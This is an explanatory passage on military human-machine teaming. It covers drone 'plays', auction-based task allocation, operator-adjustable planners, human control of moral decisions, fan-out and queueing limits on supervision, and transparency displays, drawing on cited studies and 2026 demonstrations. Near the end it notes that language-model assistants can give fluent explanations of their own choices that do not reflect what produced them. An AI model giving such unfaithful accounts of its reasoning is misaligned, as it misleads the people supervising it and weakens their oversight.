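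A *play* is a named manoeuvre that the machine has stored. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman took the idea from team sports, where players practise a move until someone only has to call its name. According to *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, by Clare, Cummings and colleagues, Miller's Playbook software grouped the common tasks of semi-autonomous vehicles into plays and gave the operator a template for each. With similar software, the sergeant would choose "watch a place" and fill in the place, the height and the end time. The play would supply the circling pattern, the camera angle and the return on low battery.

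If he leaves a blank, the play uses a default that he may not remember. The play also contains the assumptions of whoever wrote it. If the writer never thought about concealment, the drone will circle in plain view, and the enemy will see that somebody is interested in the village. Sometimes no play fits. Clare and colleagues noted that Playbook worked in an experiment but thought a fixed set of plays might be too limiting for unpredictable missions.

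A leader can give a machine a goal and constraints and leave the method to the machine. *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, from Southern Maryland News Net, describes a Navy test in December 2025 in which a simulated F/A-18 fighter directed two real target drones to defend patrol areas. When simulated enemy aircraft moved towards those areas, the drones responded without anyone steering them.

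If a goal is incomplete, a machine can achieve it and still be no use, like the vehicle that secures the ruined bridge. Suppose the sergeant asks for a report of any vehicle that leaves the village before 0500, with the drone staying above 120 metres. The enemy team leaves on foot, so the drone follows the order and reports nothing. Constraints can also contradict each other. If he adds that the drone must stay west of the river, and trees hide the village from there, no plan will satisfy the order. He needs software that reports the conflict instead of dropping one of his conditions without warning.

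### How vehicles bid for tasks

Once there are several drones, somebody or something has to decide which one goes where. Cummings and How's team at MIT worked on this with a simulation called OPS-USERS, in which one person directed four vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and attacked the hostile ones. The vehicles divided the work by the *consensus-based bundle algorithm*, a kind of auction without an auctioneer. A computer on each vehicle repeats two steps:

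1. It picks the open tasks that add most to the score of its own plan. Its bid for a task is the amount that the task adds.
2. It exchanges bids with neighbouring vehicles. Each task goes to the highest bidder, and a vehicle that has lost a task can bid for others.

The auction ends when the assignments stop changing. A bid measures what a task adds to the rest of the plan, so a drone that will pass a ford anyway can bid high for the task of looking at it.

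The vehicles need to share only their bids, not their positions or routes, to divide the tasks. Cummings and colleagues report that the method could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in under a second, and that the vehicles could continue an approved plan if they lost contact with the ground station. The algorithm guarantees that no two vehicles get the same task, but only while messages can get from every vehicle to every other. If jamming splits the group in two, each half may send a drone to the same village.

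In an invented example, two drones have to cover two tasks, and each can take only one. Task A is to watch the village and task B is to watch a ford. The scores are:

| | A: village | B: ford |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Drone 2 | 7 | 5 |

Both drones bid first for the village (A), because it adds more to each drone's plan than the ford (B) does. Drone 1 wins with a bid of 9 against drone 2's 7. Drone 2 then bids 5 for the ford, which no other drone can take, and the total is 14. If the sergeant swaps them, drone 1 scores 6 at the ford and drone 2 scores 7 at the village, for a total of 13.

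The swap is right only if he knows something the scores omit. For example, drone 1 may have an older radio that cuts out in the valley around the village. If that lowers drone 1's value there by more than one point, the swap is better. If the scores already include distance, swapping because drone 2 is closer to the village would count distance twice.

Automated planners leave some things out of their calculations. The OPS-USERS planner accounted for uncertainty about where the targets were, but treated the condition of its own vehicles as known. It also planned searches only four waypoints ahead, because the calculation grows exponentially with path length. It could therefore search nearby ground efficiently but neglect a distant wood where an experienced soldier would expect to find somebody. Operators could correct this by adding a search task there, and a replanning experiment with the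 system suggests that such help can be worthwhile.

The auction can also miss the allocation with the highest total score. If drone 2's value for the ford is 3 instead of 5, drone 1 still wins the village and the total is 12, while the swap still gives 13. Ensuring that no two vehicles take the same task does not guarantee the highest total. The sergeant can check this in his head with two drones, but four drones can divide ten tasks in more than a million ways, even ignoring the order of the tasks, and he will rarely find a better allocation by looking at the screen.

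In OPS-USERS he could not have made the swap directly, because operators could not assign tasks to individual vehicles. They could create a task, give it a priority and let the vehicles bid again. This restriction is frustrating for an operator who can see which drone should go, but it spares them from managing each vehicle. In a system that allows the swap, he should also correct the score if he can. Otherwise the next auction may send drone 1 back into the valley.

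### Changing what the planner values

The planner scores plans with a formula called the *objective function*. Engineers usually fix it in advance, so it reflects what they thought would matter. Clare and colleagues tested whether operators would do better if they could change the function during a mission. The study had 30 participants, who used OPS-USERS. Most were students, and only one had military experience.

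Ten participants had a planner with a fixed formula. The other twenty could choose among five priorities: covering ground, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking known targets, attacking hostile ones, and saving fuel. Ten of them could choose only one priority at a time, and ten could choose any combination. A chosen priority had a weight of 1, and most of the others had 0.05. Attacking hostile targets had a weight of zero unless the operator chose it, so that the planner would not schedule attacks without permission.

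These settings had side effects that an operator could easily forget. If the operator chose only ground coverage, the vehicles stopped following targets they had already found and did not carry out the operator's search tasks.

Each participant ran two 20-minute missions with four vehicles, one of them armed. The instructions stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other, from searching, to search tasks in named areas, to close tracking, and finally to destroying every hostile target.

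The people who could combine priorities rated their own performance and confidence higher than the other two groups did. They changed the priorities an average of 12.4 times, compared with 28.3 for the people restricted to one priority, who apparently had to keep switching to get an acceptable plan. But the three groups did not differ significantly in the ground they covered, the targets they found and tracked, or the hostile targets they destroyed. With ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, a leader should not treat a feeling of control as evidence of better results.

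The adjustable planners did help with some things. People who had them were better at correcting the labels of unknown targets when new intelligence arrived, which suggests they were following the mission more closely. Those restricted to one priority also found the most targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding targets was the main job.

The same group made the worst mistakes. Three of its members destroyed a hostile target when the rules of engagement forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. If the type of planner made no difference, all three would fall in that group only about 3% of the time, though three people are too few to be sure that it did. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether inexperience, training or the design caused the mistakes. The operators were in the loop, since every launch in the simulation needed their approval, and these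 three approved the forbidden attacks.

Some participants thought that the planner made poor choices, such as leaving vehicles apparently idle. One who could combine priorities wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." They may have been wrong about the quality of the plans, since they knew little about how the algorithm worked. An earlier study by Forest and others, which Clare and colleagues summarise, shows why this is hard to judge. Six participants planned drone missions in advance and were told to maximise the value of the targets and minimise the time. The plans scored best on those two measures when participants could not change the formula. Participants later explained that they had also considered other things, including risk, so they had either made the plans worse or improved them in a way that the researchers had not chosen to measure.

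### Keeping moral decisions with people

Some choices should not depend on weights in a planner. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues in the Netherlands define a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as safety or privacy. They want people to make all such decisions, although a machine may carry them out. To arrange this, they use *team design patterns*, reusable ways of dividing work between people and machines.

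For example, a drone that surveys an area from low altitude may find civilians there. In one pattern, a person decides before the flight that the drone must not fly low over civilians, and the drone follows this rule during the mission. In another, the drone flies as planned while a person watches. If civilians appear, that person takes over and decides whether a thorough search matters more than their privacy. In a variant, the software detects the civilians and alerts the person, who still makes the decision. Designers can also combine these patterns, so that someone sets the rule beforehand and someone confirms the drone's choice just before it acts.

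People who decide beforehand have time to think, but they know less about the situation. If they wait until they are in it, they have current information but perhaps no time to use it. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping the ability to make late adjustments.

Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that there is no sharp boundary between making a decision and carrying it out. The drone can follow the rule about civilians only if its software recognises them. A person who gives a vaguer order makes less of the decision. A guided torpedo carries out a choice that its crew made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship has more room for error. An uncrewed boat told to neutralise "threats" has even more, because its software determines what counts as a threat.

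A pattern in which the person takes over also needs a way to hand over the task. Suppose the drone flies at 15 metres a second and detects people 300 metres ahead. It will be above them in 20 seconds. The sergeant, who is talking to a driver, needs 30 seconds to notice the alert, find the right video and understand it. By then the drone has flown 150 metres past them, and he is in the moral crumple zone, where he can be blamed for an outcome he had too little time to control.

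Van Diggelen and colleagues say that the person must be available and aware of the situation, and that the transfer must not come as a surprise. The sergeant's drone should therefore alert him earlier or do something safe while it waits, such as climb and circle. The alert should give him the reason and the location, so that he does not have to search for them. He should then confirm that he has taken over, much as pilots tell each other who has the controls. Otherwise, the drone may keep waiting for his decision while he thinks it has already decided. When he hands the task back, he has to say whether his decision also applies to the next group of people the drone finds.

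Eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a related virtual reality mission with unarmed robot dogs. Some said they wanted to keep control but did not want to approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they could not tell what it was doing. The first complaint supports making more decisions in advance, but the second suggests that this may not be enough. The trial shows what soldiers want from such a team, but it did not test particular design patterns, because Van Diggelen and colleagues had not yet built them into the scenario.

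Software can also move tasks between people and machines according to how busy the people are. *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming* (Begum and Aqlan, 2025) reviews several such schemes, which researchers had tested in simulation. A platoon leader using such a scheme would also have to keep track of which tasks are hers at a given moment.

### Two demonstrations in 2026

In the spring of 2026, a pilot in an F-35 fighter used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone. The drone stood in for a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a type of semi-autonomous aircraft that the US Air Force wants to fly beside its fighters. According to GA-ASI (2026), the General Atomics company that makes the MQ-20, the pilot used a satellite link to order the drone to carry out tactical manoeuvres (roughly, plays), change its waypoints and send back data about other aircraft. The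 drone's flight lasted three and a half hours, according to Autonodyne, which makes the tablet software.

The F-35 was on the ground, and Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force F-35 Fighter Commands MQ-20 Avenger Drone* could not establish whether it later joined the drone in the air. The trial showed that the tablet, the link and the drone's software worked together, but not that a pilot could direct a drone while flying. A pilot in a parked aircraft can study the tablet at length. The pilot in the trial also had only one drone to direct, and neither company reported how hard he had to work or how often the drone did something he had not intended. Airforce Technology reports that the Air Force plans more flight tests and will develop tactics and procedures for such teams.

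Pilots have given orders from the air in other tests. GA-ASI (2026) announced in February that a piloted F-22 had commanded an MQ-20 during a live engagement. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in October an airborne F-22 pilot gave high-level orders to a YFQ-44A, one of the aircraft the Air Force is developing for this role. The drone's software turned the orders into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. This removes the objection that the pilot was sitting on a runway. But the report doesn't specify the manoeuvres or give any measure of the pilot's workload, and it describes only one drone.

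The Navy tested a link between human planning and autonomous flight on September 10, during an exercise called Gray Flag. Its staff wrote a mission plan with timed instructions for an MQ-20, sent it to the aircraft and watched the aircraft carry it out, according to Ceder (2026). Most of the leader's work therefore came before take-off. The Navy's programme manager told reporters that this link "can reduce the burden on our operators". The claim is plausible because nobody had to translate the plan by hand, but Ceder reports no measurements of the burden.

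The manufacturer's press release, published in Seapower Magazine as *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026), claims more: that the autonomy software understood the commander's intent and adapted the plan in real time. But it adds that the Navy's planning system gave the software the objectives, constraints and threat information in a standard format, so people had already spelled out much of what the software was supposed to understand. Neither account describes the software inferring a limit that nobody had entered, as the sergeant did when she rejected the ford beside the refugee camp. The exercise also mixed real and simulated participants, so it provides little evidence of how a full team of real aircraft would perform under fire.

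In April, GA-ASI (2026) said the project would also demonstrate how planners set rules of engagement and decision thresholds for the AI, and that F/A-18 fighters would help show the coordination. Neither Ceder nor Seapower Magazine reports results for the rules or the thresholds.

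## How many machines one person can lead

The F-35 and F-22 pilots in those tests each directed one drone. The sergeant in the engineer platoon has two trucks, several drones and a turret, and can deal with only one of them at a time. The number of machines he can lead depends mainly on how long each one can operate without him and how long he takes to correct it when something goes wrong.

### Neglect tolerance and fan-out

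*Neglect tolerance* (NT) is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up, including the time to work out what is wrong. Suppose a drone searches well for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the sergeant's attention. Once he has dealt with it, he has 120 seconds free, which is enough to deal with 120/30 = 4 others before the first one needs him again. He can therefore run five drones. In general:

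fan-out = NT/IT + 1

*Fan-out* is the estimated number of machines one person can direct at once. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the inverse of the share of a person's time that one robot demands. If each drone takes 30 of every 150 seconds, or a fifth of the operator's time, one operator can direct five drones. The paper also found that researchers use "neglect tolerance" in several senses, including a machine's idle time, so figures from different laboratories may not be comparable.

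The fan-out also depends on the search quality the sergeant will accept. If he accepts a less thorough search and this doubles the neglect tolerance to 240 seconds, the fan-out rises to nine with the same drones.

Even five is optimistic, because it requires each drone to need help at the moment he finishes with the previous one. In practice two drones will need him at once, or one will go wrong without his noticing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

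fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits 30 seconds before the operator gets to it, the fan-out is 120/60 + 1 = 3, so the operator can lead three drones instead of five.

This version treats the time a drone spends waiting as if it used up the sergeant's time. That is reasonable when he is idle because he has missed a problem, but less so when he is helping another drone, since the formula then counts the same seconds twice. Cummings and Mitchell offered the formula as a more cautious upper limit, not as a prediction of how many machines a person could actually control.

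### The leader as a queue

A more exact method treats the leader as a clerk at a counter and the machines as customers, so that queueing theory can estimate the waiting time instead of assuming it. The table uses the same averages of 120 and 30 seconds, but the actual times vary at random, each following an exponential distribution, as in the standard model.

| Drones | Share of time the sergeant is busy | Average wait for his attention | Drones working acceptably without him, on average |
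|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 14 seconds | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 24 seconds | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 37 seconds | 3.2 |
| 6 | 88% | 54 seconds | 3.5 |
| 8 | 97% | 98 seconds | 3.9 |

With five drones, the sergeant has nothing to fix a fifth of the time, yet a drone that needs him waits, on average, longer than he takes to fix it. Going from five drones to eight adds less than one working drone. The extra three do little harm if drones hover somewhere safe while they wait, but they are a liability if waiting drones keep flying towards the enemy.

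The second column is his *utilisation*, the share of time he is busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite three studies for the claim that performance falls significantly when operators are busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard the sergeant should have three or four drones, not five.

The table partly explains why a limit might lie below 100%, because waits grow at an increasing rate as he gets busier. But it shows no sudden change at 70%. If performance does drop near that point, the cause is probably that the person has too little time left to look ahead or to notice a machine that has not raised an alarm. Cummings and Mitchell call utilisation a gross measure because it combines different kinds of interaction. It is best used as a planning rule, and a low figure is not always safer, because people with too little to do get bored and miss things too.

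Under this rule, if the lieutenant's thirty soldiers take up half her time, only 20% is left below the threshold, which is enough for one drone. This is a good reason to put the sergeant in charge of the machines.

### Four drones and twelve operators

Cummings and Mitchell tested their ideas on 12 people, nine of them serving officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated drones that attacked air-defence targets. The drones flew themselves, and the operator changed their plans when something unexpected happened, such as a new threat on the route.

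The software came in four versions, each used by three operators. One presented the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. The fourth armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Each operator ran one session with seven unexpected events and one with thirteen.

Most of the waiting, 63% in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones, occurred because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in a queue behind another drone and 82 seconds while the operator worked on the problem. In the busier sessions, including waiting reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% with automatic firing and by up to 67% with other versions of the software. These percentages are rough because only three people used each version,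 but they suggest that quicker controls alone would not have helped much.

The version with warnings and suggestions produced the worst scores in the busier sessions, lower even than those with the plain table. Its users became preoccupied with smoothing the schedule and lost track of the drones. Under pressure, they also treated bottlenecks forecast for 15 minutes ahead and for five minutes ahead as equally certain.

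In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell described how two overloaded operators acted in the same experiment. One concentrated on two drones at a time, missed three targets and let one drone stray slightly into a dangerous area. The other tried to keep up with all four. He missed six targets, sent a drone through a threat area, and left another circling for almost five minutes before he realised that it had stopped following the plan. He eventually sent two drones home, but too late to save the mission.

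So the sergeant should decide before the mission which machines he will stop controlling first if he is overwhelmed. Each of those machines needs something safe to do without him. A spare drone can fly home, but a truck that stops halfway down the lane blocks everyone behind it.

Fan-out also does not measure the quality of decisions, and a person can reach every machine in time but give it the wrong order. Operators sometimes got a message that a target was no longer on the list. They destroyed seven such targets by mistake in the busier sessions and one in the quieter sessions. The busier sessions had more chances for this error, nominally three per person instead of two, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

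### Telling the leader where to look

If unnoticed problems cause most of the waiting, software could tell the leader which machine needs attention. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) summarises two experiments on this by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh. Operators had to find and mark victims in a simulated disaster while fixing robots that broke down.

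In the first experiment, every failure took about the same effort to fix. Some operators had no help, some had an alarm panel that listed all the broken robots, and others had a first-come-first-served queue that sent them to one robot at a time. Both aids were better than no help, but the panel was better than the queue. The queue should have worked as well as the panel, because the order of repair should not have mattered when the failures were alike.

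In the second experiment, some failures took longer to fix than others. A stuck robot or a frozen camera was quick to fix, a robot that responded late to commands took longer, and a broken map display took longest. Here the order of repairs does matter. Suppose three robots break down in turn and take 90, 30 and 10 seconds to fix. If the operator fixes them in order of arrival, they are ready after 90, 120 and 130 seconds, an average of 113. If the operator starts with the shortest job, the total work is the same, but the robots are ready after 10, 40 and 130 seconds, an average of 60.

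Shortest-job-first should therefore have worked clearly best, but people fixed robots about equally well with it and with the alarm panel, and better with either than with first-come-first-served. Those with the panel achieved this without following the shortest-first order.

Sycara took the results as evidence that people switch between tasks efficiently when they can choose when to switch and what to do next. The theory probably left out the time it takes to switch. An operator directed to a robot has to work out where it is and what it was doing, whereas one who can choose may finish a thought first and then pick a robot nearby. Cummings and Mitchell also recognised this delay but could not measure it separately. The delay would also explain why Sycara concluded that schedulers need more information, such as where the robots are.

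Operators who used the queues still missed fewer victims and reported less mental workload than those who used the panel. Finding more victims matters to the sergeant because his drones are there to find mines. Only shortest-job-first was among the best at both repairs and finding victims. It would need changes for combat, because it would have him unfreeze two cameras before attending to a truck under fire if the truck would take longer.

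### Where the formula fails

The fan-out formula assumes identical machines. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) reports an experiment in which 18 people watched for hazards to an autonomous ground vehicle and to a drone. They understood less of what was happening with the drone, and their workload was higher with it than with the ground vehicle. Adding a drone may therefore burden a leader more than adding a ground vehicle.

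For a mixed set of machines, it is better to add up the share of the sergeant's time that each one needs. If a truck needs 30 seconds in every 300 and a drone needs 30 in every 150, two trucks and two drones take 60% of his time. A third drone raises that to 80%. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes one simulation of such a mixture, in which a single operator supervises aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles together.

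The assumption that the machines are independent is harder to fix. When a drone spots a mine in the lane, both trucks have to stop and the turret has to cover them, so one event puts four machines in the queue at once. The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of machines, since five machines form ten pairs and eight form 28.

Finally, the formula assumes that a neglected machine performs worse over time. Many do, though sometimes suddenly, as when an engine fails. But some robot swarms perform better if a new order comes late, a property called *neglect benevolence*.

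### One person and a hundred robots

Sycara distinguishes between robots that need individual attention and swarms that a person can command as a unit. Each robot that needs individual attention adds to the person's work, but one order can cover a swarm of ten robots or a hundred.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in the field with its OFFSET programme, which aimed to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots to use in cities. The contractor Raytheon BBN reported that one operator controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones in the final trial, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The operator chose tactics for groups, much like the plays in the previous section, and the software assigned drones to them. Julie Adams of Oregon State University, whose group was part of the Raytheon BBN team, later reported that the commanders' estimated workload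 often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time.

This is compatible with a fan-out of five if the five are groups, since five groups of 25 drones make 125. But the drones still break down individually. If each needs 30 seconds of help every two hours, 125 drones take up 52% of one person's time, not counting the time spent giving orders. A swarm commander can avoid this only by ignoring most failures, which is sensible with cheap scouts but not with trucks carrying explosives. The headline number also leaves out the people who charge, launch and recover the drones.

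Somebody also has to look at what the swarm finds. According to Sycara, using the information took 77% of the human effort in Predator drone operations. Her group tried replacing live video with a queue of still images, each chosen to show ground the others did not. Ten stills covered 70% of the area seen in six 15-minute videos, and operators made fewer errors and found no fewer victims. The sergeant might accept this for a first look at a village, but for a mine search he would have to ask about the 30% of the area the stills missed.

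### From operating one machine to commanding a formation

Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, the retired soldiers who assessed Ukraine's ground robots, expect the Army to pass through four stages. As Military Times summarises them, soldiers first operate individual systems, then supervise several, then coordinate teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and finally command autonomous formations through mission command. Rowland and Hester argue that a brigade cannot expand its use of autonomous vehicles if each one needs a soldier to control it continuously.

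At the first stage, a machine has almost no neglect tolerance, so its operator has a fan-out of one. The second stage needs machines that can go longer without help. At the third, the leader also has soldiers to attend to, which leaves less time for machines. At the fourth, the leader counts whole units instead of vehicles, and these units solve most of their problems themselves. Better software for each vehicle would not be enough to reach the fourth stage.

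Much of the fighting in Ukraine is still at the first stage. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission needs a pilot for every drone, plus someone to watch the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds and an engineer, which is more than one person per machine. A US Army experiment at Fort Carson went a little further, with two crewed control vehicles manoeuvring four robotic ones, according to Roque's *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*. Because each control vehicle carried a crew, there were still fewer than two robots per person.

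The Army Research Laboratory simulation published on September 30, 2026 comes closest to the third stage. According to Military Times, the soldiers found effective ways to coordinate, and the researchers concluded that such teaming was feasible under the conditions they tested. The summary doesn't include the number of machines per person, however. Thirteen people shared two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a supply of small drones, so the simulation barely tested one person leading many machines.

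The finding that workload stayed stable also needs care, because it comes from the soldiers' own ratings, and people do not feel burdened by problems they have not noticed. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the longest waits occurred when operators had not noticed that a drone had a problem. To show that the formation could handle more machines, a study would also have to measure how long the machines waited for help and what went wrong while they waited.

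Radio jamming is probably the largest obstacle to the later stages. If the enemy cuts the link for ten minutes, a drone with a neglect tolerance of two minutes performs badly for the other eight, however attentive the sergeant is. A fourth-stage formation would have to keep working through such a gap, even when it met something its designers had not foreseen. Another Army Research Laboratory study, on autonomous reconnaissance, listed communications among the problems needing more research, along with trust, shared understanding and cognitive load. Rowland and Hester want brigades to find these failures by training with large numbers of machines at their home bases.

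Major General Cain Baker, who commands the Army Aviation Center of Excellence, said in October that several iPads in a helicopter cockpit already overload the crew, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*. He wants drones that share information with each other and manoeuvre around a threat without referring every sighting back to the cockpit, as the crews of scout helicopters used to do. This would raise the drones' neglect tolerance, but the pilot would know less about what they had seen. With scout helicopters, he could rely on the crew's judgment about what was worth a radio call.

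The Army's planned trials of whole autonomous units will involve all five of its corps, according to MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026). The Army is also creating military specialties for drones and robotics. The trials could produce the numbers that the September simulation did not, if the Army counts everyone a company needs to keep its machines working, including mechanics and the soldiers who recover stuck trucks.

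## Knowing what the machines are doing

The longer a drone can work without help, the more drones a sergeant can lead and the less he sees of each one. When one goes wrong, he has to find out what it has been doing since he last looked, often while the others are still flying.

### Perceiving, understanding and foreseeing

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, proposed these three levels. Each level builds on the one before, as Bhaskara (2017) explains in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence department.

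Suppose the lead truck stops 40 metres into the lane. The lieutenant perceives this when she sees its icon stop moving. She understands it if she knows that the truck has detected disturbed earth and is waiting for a drone to inspect it. She can foresee what comes next if she also knows that the drone is two minutes away and that the truck will drive on if the ground is clear. If she knows only that the truck has stopped, she has correct information but can't tell whether she needs to do anything.

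### How leaders lose track

A lieutenant who is "on the loop" supervises a machine and can stop it, but may still know too little about what it is doing to judge when to. Psychologists call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) attributes it to lapses in monitoring, misplaced trust, poor feedback from the machine, and the low engagement of people who have little to do.

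Monitoring is dull. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, to simulate a radar operator's work, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Staying alert is harder when the machines are better. A sergeant whose truck gets stuck every hour will stay alert, but he won't if it happens only every two months. He also has other work to do, and watching a self-driving truck full time would defeat the purpose of having one.

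The machine's state is also hard to see. A lost driver slows down, looks around and asks for help, but a truck whose estimate of its own position has drifted by five metres may drive as smoothly as before until it leaves the cleared lane.

People also lose skills they don't practice. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate what they can and leave people the rest, so a person takes over when the job is hardest, and with little recent practice. A sergeant who last steered a truck by hand in the spring may next have to do it in a minefield under fire.

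More automation improves performance when everything works but makes failures harder to recover from. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites it as a concern for the newest military software. Automation can still be worthwhile. If self-driving trucks save the platoon two minutes on each of 99 crossings and delay it by an hour on the hundredth, the platoon still saves time overall. But that saving doesn't make up for the delay if the platoon spends the hour under artillery fire.

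The risk depends on which part of the job the machine takes over. The National Academies committee drew these conclusions from experiments with different levels of automation, but the examples are invented.

| What the AI does | Example | Likely effect on the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people understand events | Puts drone images and soldiers' reports on one map | Most useful, with the least risk of losing track |
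| Recommends a decision | Suggests where to open the lane | Can help if the leader can see the basis for it, but may bias the decision |
| Carries out a task to a person's specifications | Drives a truck along a set route | Less work, but somebody has to keep monitoring it |
| Does the whole job, from gathering information to acting | Finds a lane and sends the trucks through | Greatest risk of losing track, and of suffering the consequences when the AI is wrong |

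The committee found that people understand more when they keep part of the job, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Another remedy is to give them back the whole job from time to time. In experiments, periods of manual control kept operators more engaged and helped them retain their skills. The few studies that compared letting the operator choose when to switch with letting the software choose mostly favoured the operator. The sergeant could drive the lead truck himself on the quiet road to the minefield, but once the shooting starts he may be too busy to decide when to switch.

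### What a display can show

Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory turned Endsley's levels into a model of what a machine should show its operator. For the stopped truck, a display that follows the model would include:

1. what the truck is doing and plans to do: it has stopped and is waiting for drone 3;
2. why: its camera has found disturbed earth six metres ahead;
3. what it expects, and how sure it is: the drone will arrive in two minutes and the ground is probably clear, but the camera is less reliable on wet soil.

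Chen's team noted that a leader does not always need all three. If a shell is about to land, the lieutenant may need only the plan and its expected result.

The best-known test is *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), by Mercado and colleagues. College students directed a simulated group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Every student did eight missions with each of three displays. One showed only the plans, another added the agent's reasons, and the third also showed uncertainty, for instance about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

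In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as new intelligence or the commander's intent. A student who always followed the recommendation would therefore have been right 62.5% of the time.

When the recommendation was right, students who saw the reasons accepted it 87% of the time, about 11 points more than those who saw only the plans. Also showing them the uncertainty raised this to 89%, which Bhaskara reports as no real difference. With the fullest display, students were best overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Their workload and response time did not increase.

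The experiment suited explanations because the students had information the agent lacked. Someone who knows the commander wants speed can spot the mistake on seeing that the agent prioritized coverage. But when a faulty sensor misleads the truck and the lieutenant has no other view of the ground, a clear explanation will only show her how the truck reached a false conclusion.

Explanations can also slow decisions. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by Chen's group, describes a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues in which people again made the best decisions with the fullest display but took longer. In another simulation, people monitored a robotic mule that carried supplies for infantry. They understood and predicted it better when the display showed its expected results as well as its reasons, but adding its uncertainty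 didn't help further.

More detail can also lead people to make worse decisions. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested changes to a convoy's route. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, people accepted its suggestions less automatically and chose better routes. When it added the age of the report, such as one hour, they did about as badly as with no reason. The age was relevant, but people may not have known how to interpret it, since fog can clear in an hour or last all day. In a second experiment, participants received information about both routes. The reasons then gave little help to anyone, and seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

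So the lieutenant's display should probably give the reason in a few words and state the uncertainty in a form she can act on, such as "ground not checked since the rain" rather than "confidence 0.71".

The National Academies committee points out that transparency helps only once a person's attention is on the machine. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, a better explanation on a screen no one was reading would not have shortened the longest waits. A machine needs some way to attract attention when it meets something unusual, which is difficult if its designers did not foresee the event.

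### Newer evidence and language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have not settled how much explanations help. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* calls the experimental evidence promising but incomplete. Transparency tends to improve awareness and performance, but some displays add mental work, and the results differ between tasks. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, found that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. This may be appropriate, because operators should trust a plan less when an explanation helps them see that it is bad.

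Professionals judge a machine by its conduct as well as its explanations. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings on software agents that direct aircraft. Controllers found the agents' explanations helpful "to some extent". Their trust depended on whether they could make sense of the explanations during live work and whether they thought the agent had acted as a competent controller would. Soldiers may well judge a truck the same way, and explaining a route on a display will not make up for choosing one that any driver would call stupid.

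Language models let a leader ask questions in plain words, such as why the truck has stopped. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated drone search for casualties rated their mental demand, effort and frustration lower with an AI assistant than without one. These ratings do not show that participants understood the situation better, because the assistant may have found what mattered or participants may have stopped checking.

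Language models bring a new problem because their explanations of their own choices are also generated text and may not describe what produced those choices. A fluent but false explanation is harder to notice than a missing one. It is safer for the assistant to retrieve the truck's recorded sensor reading and show it beside the answer, so that the sergeant can compare the two.

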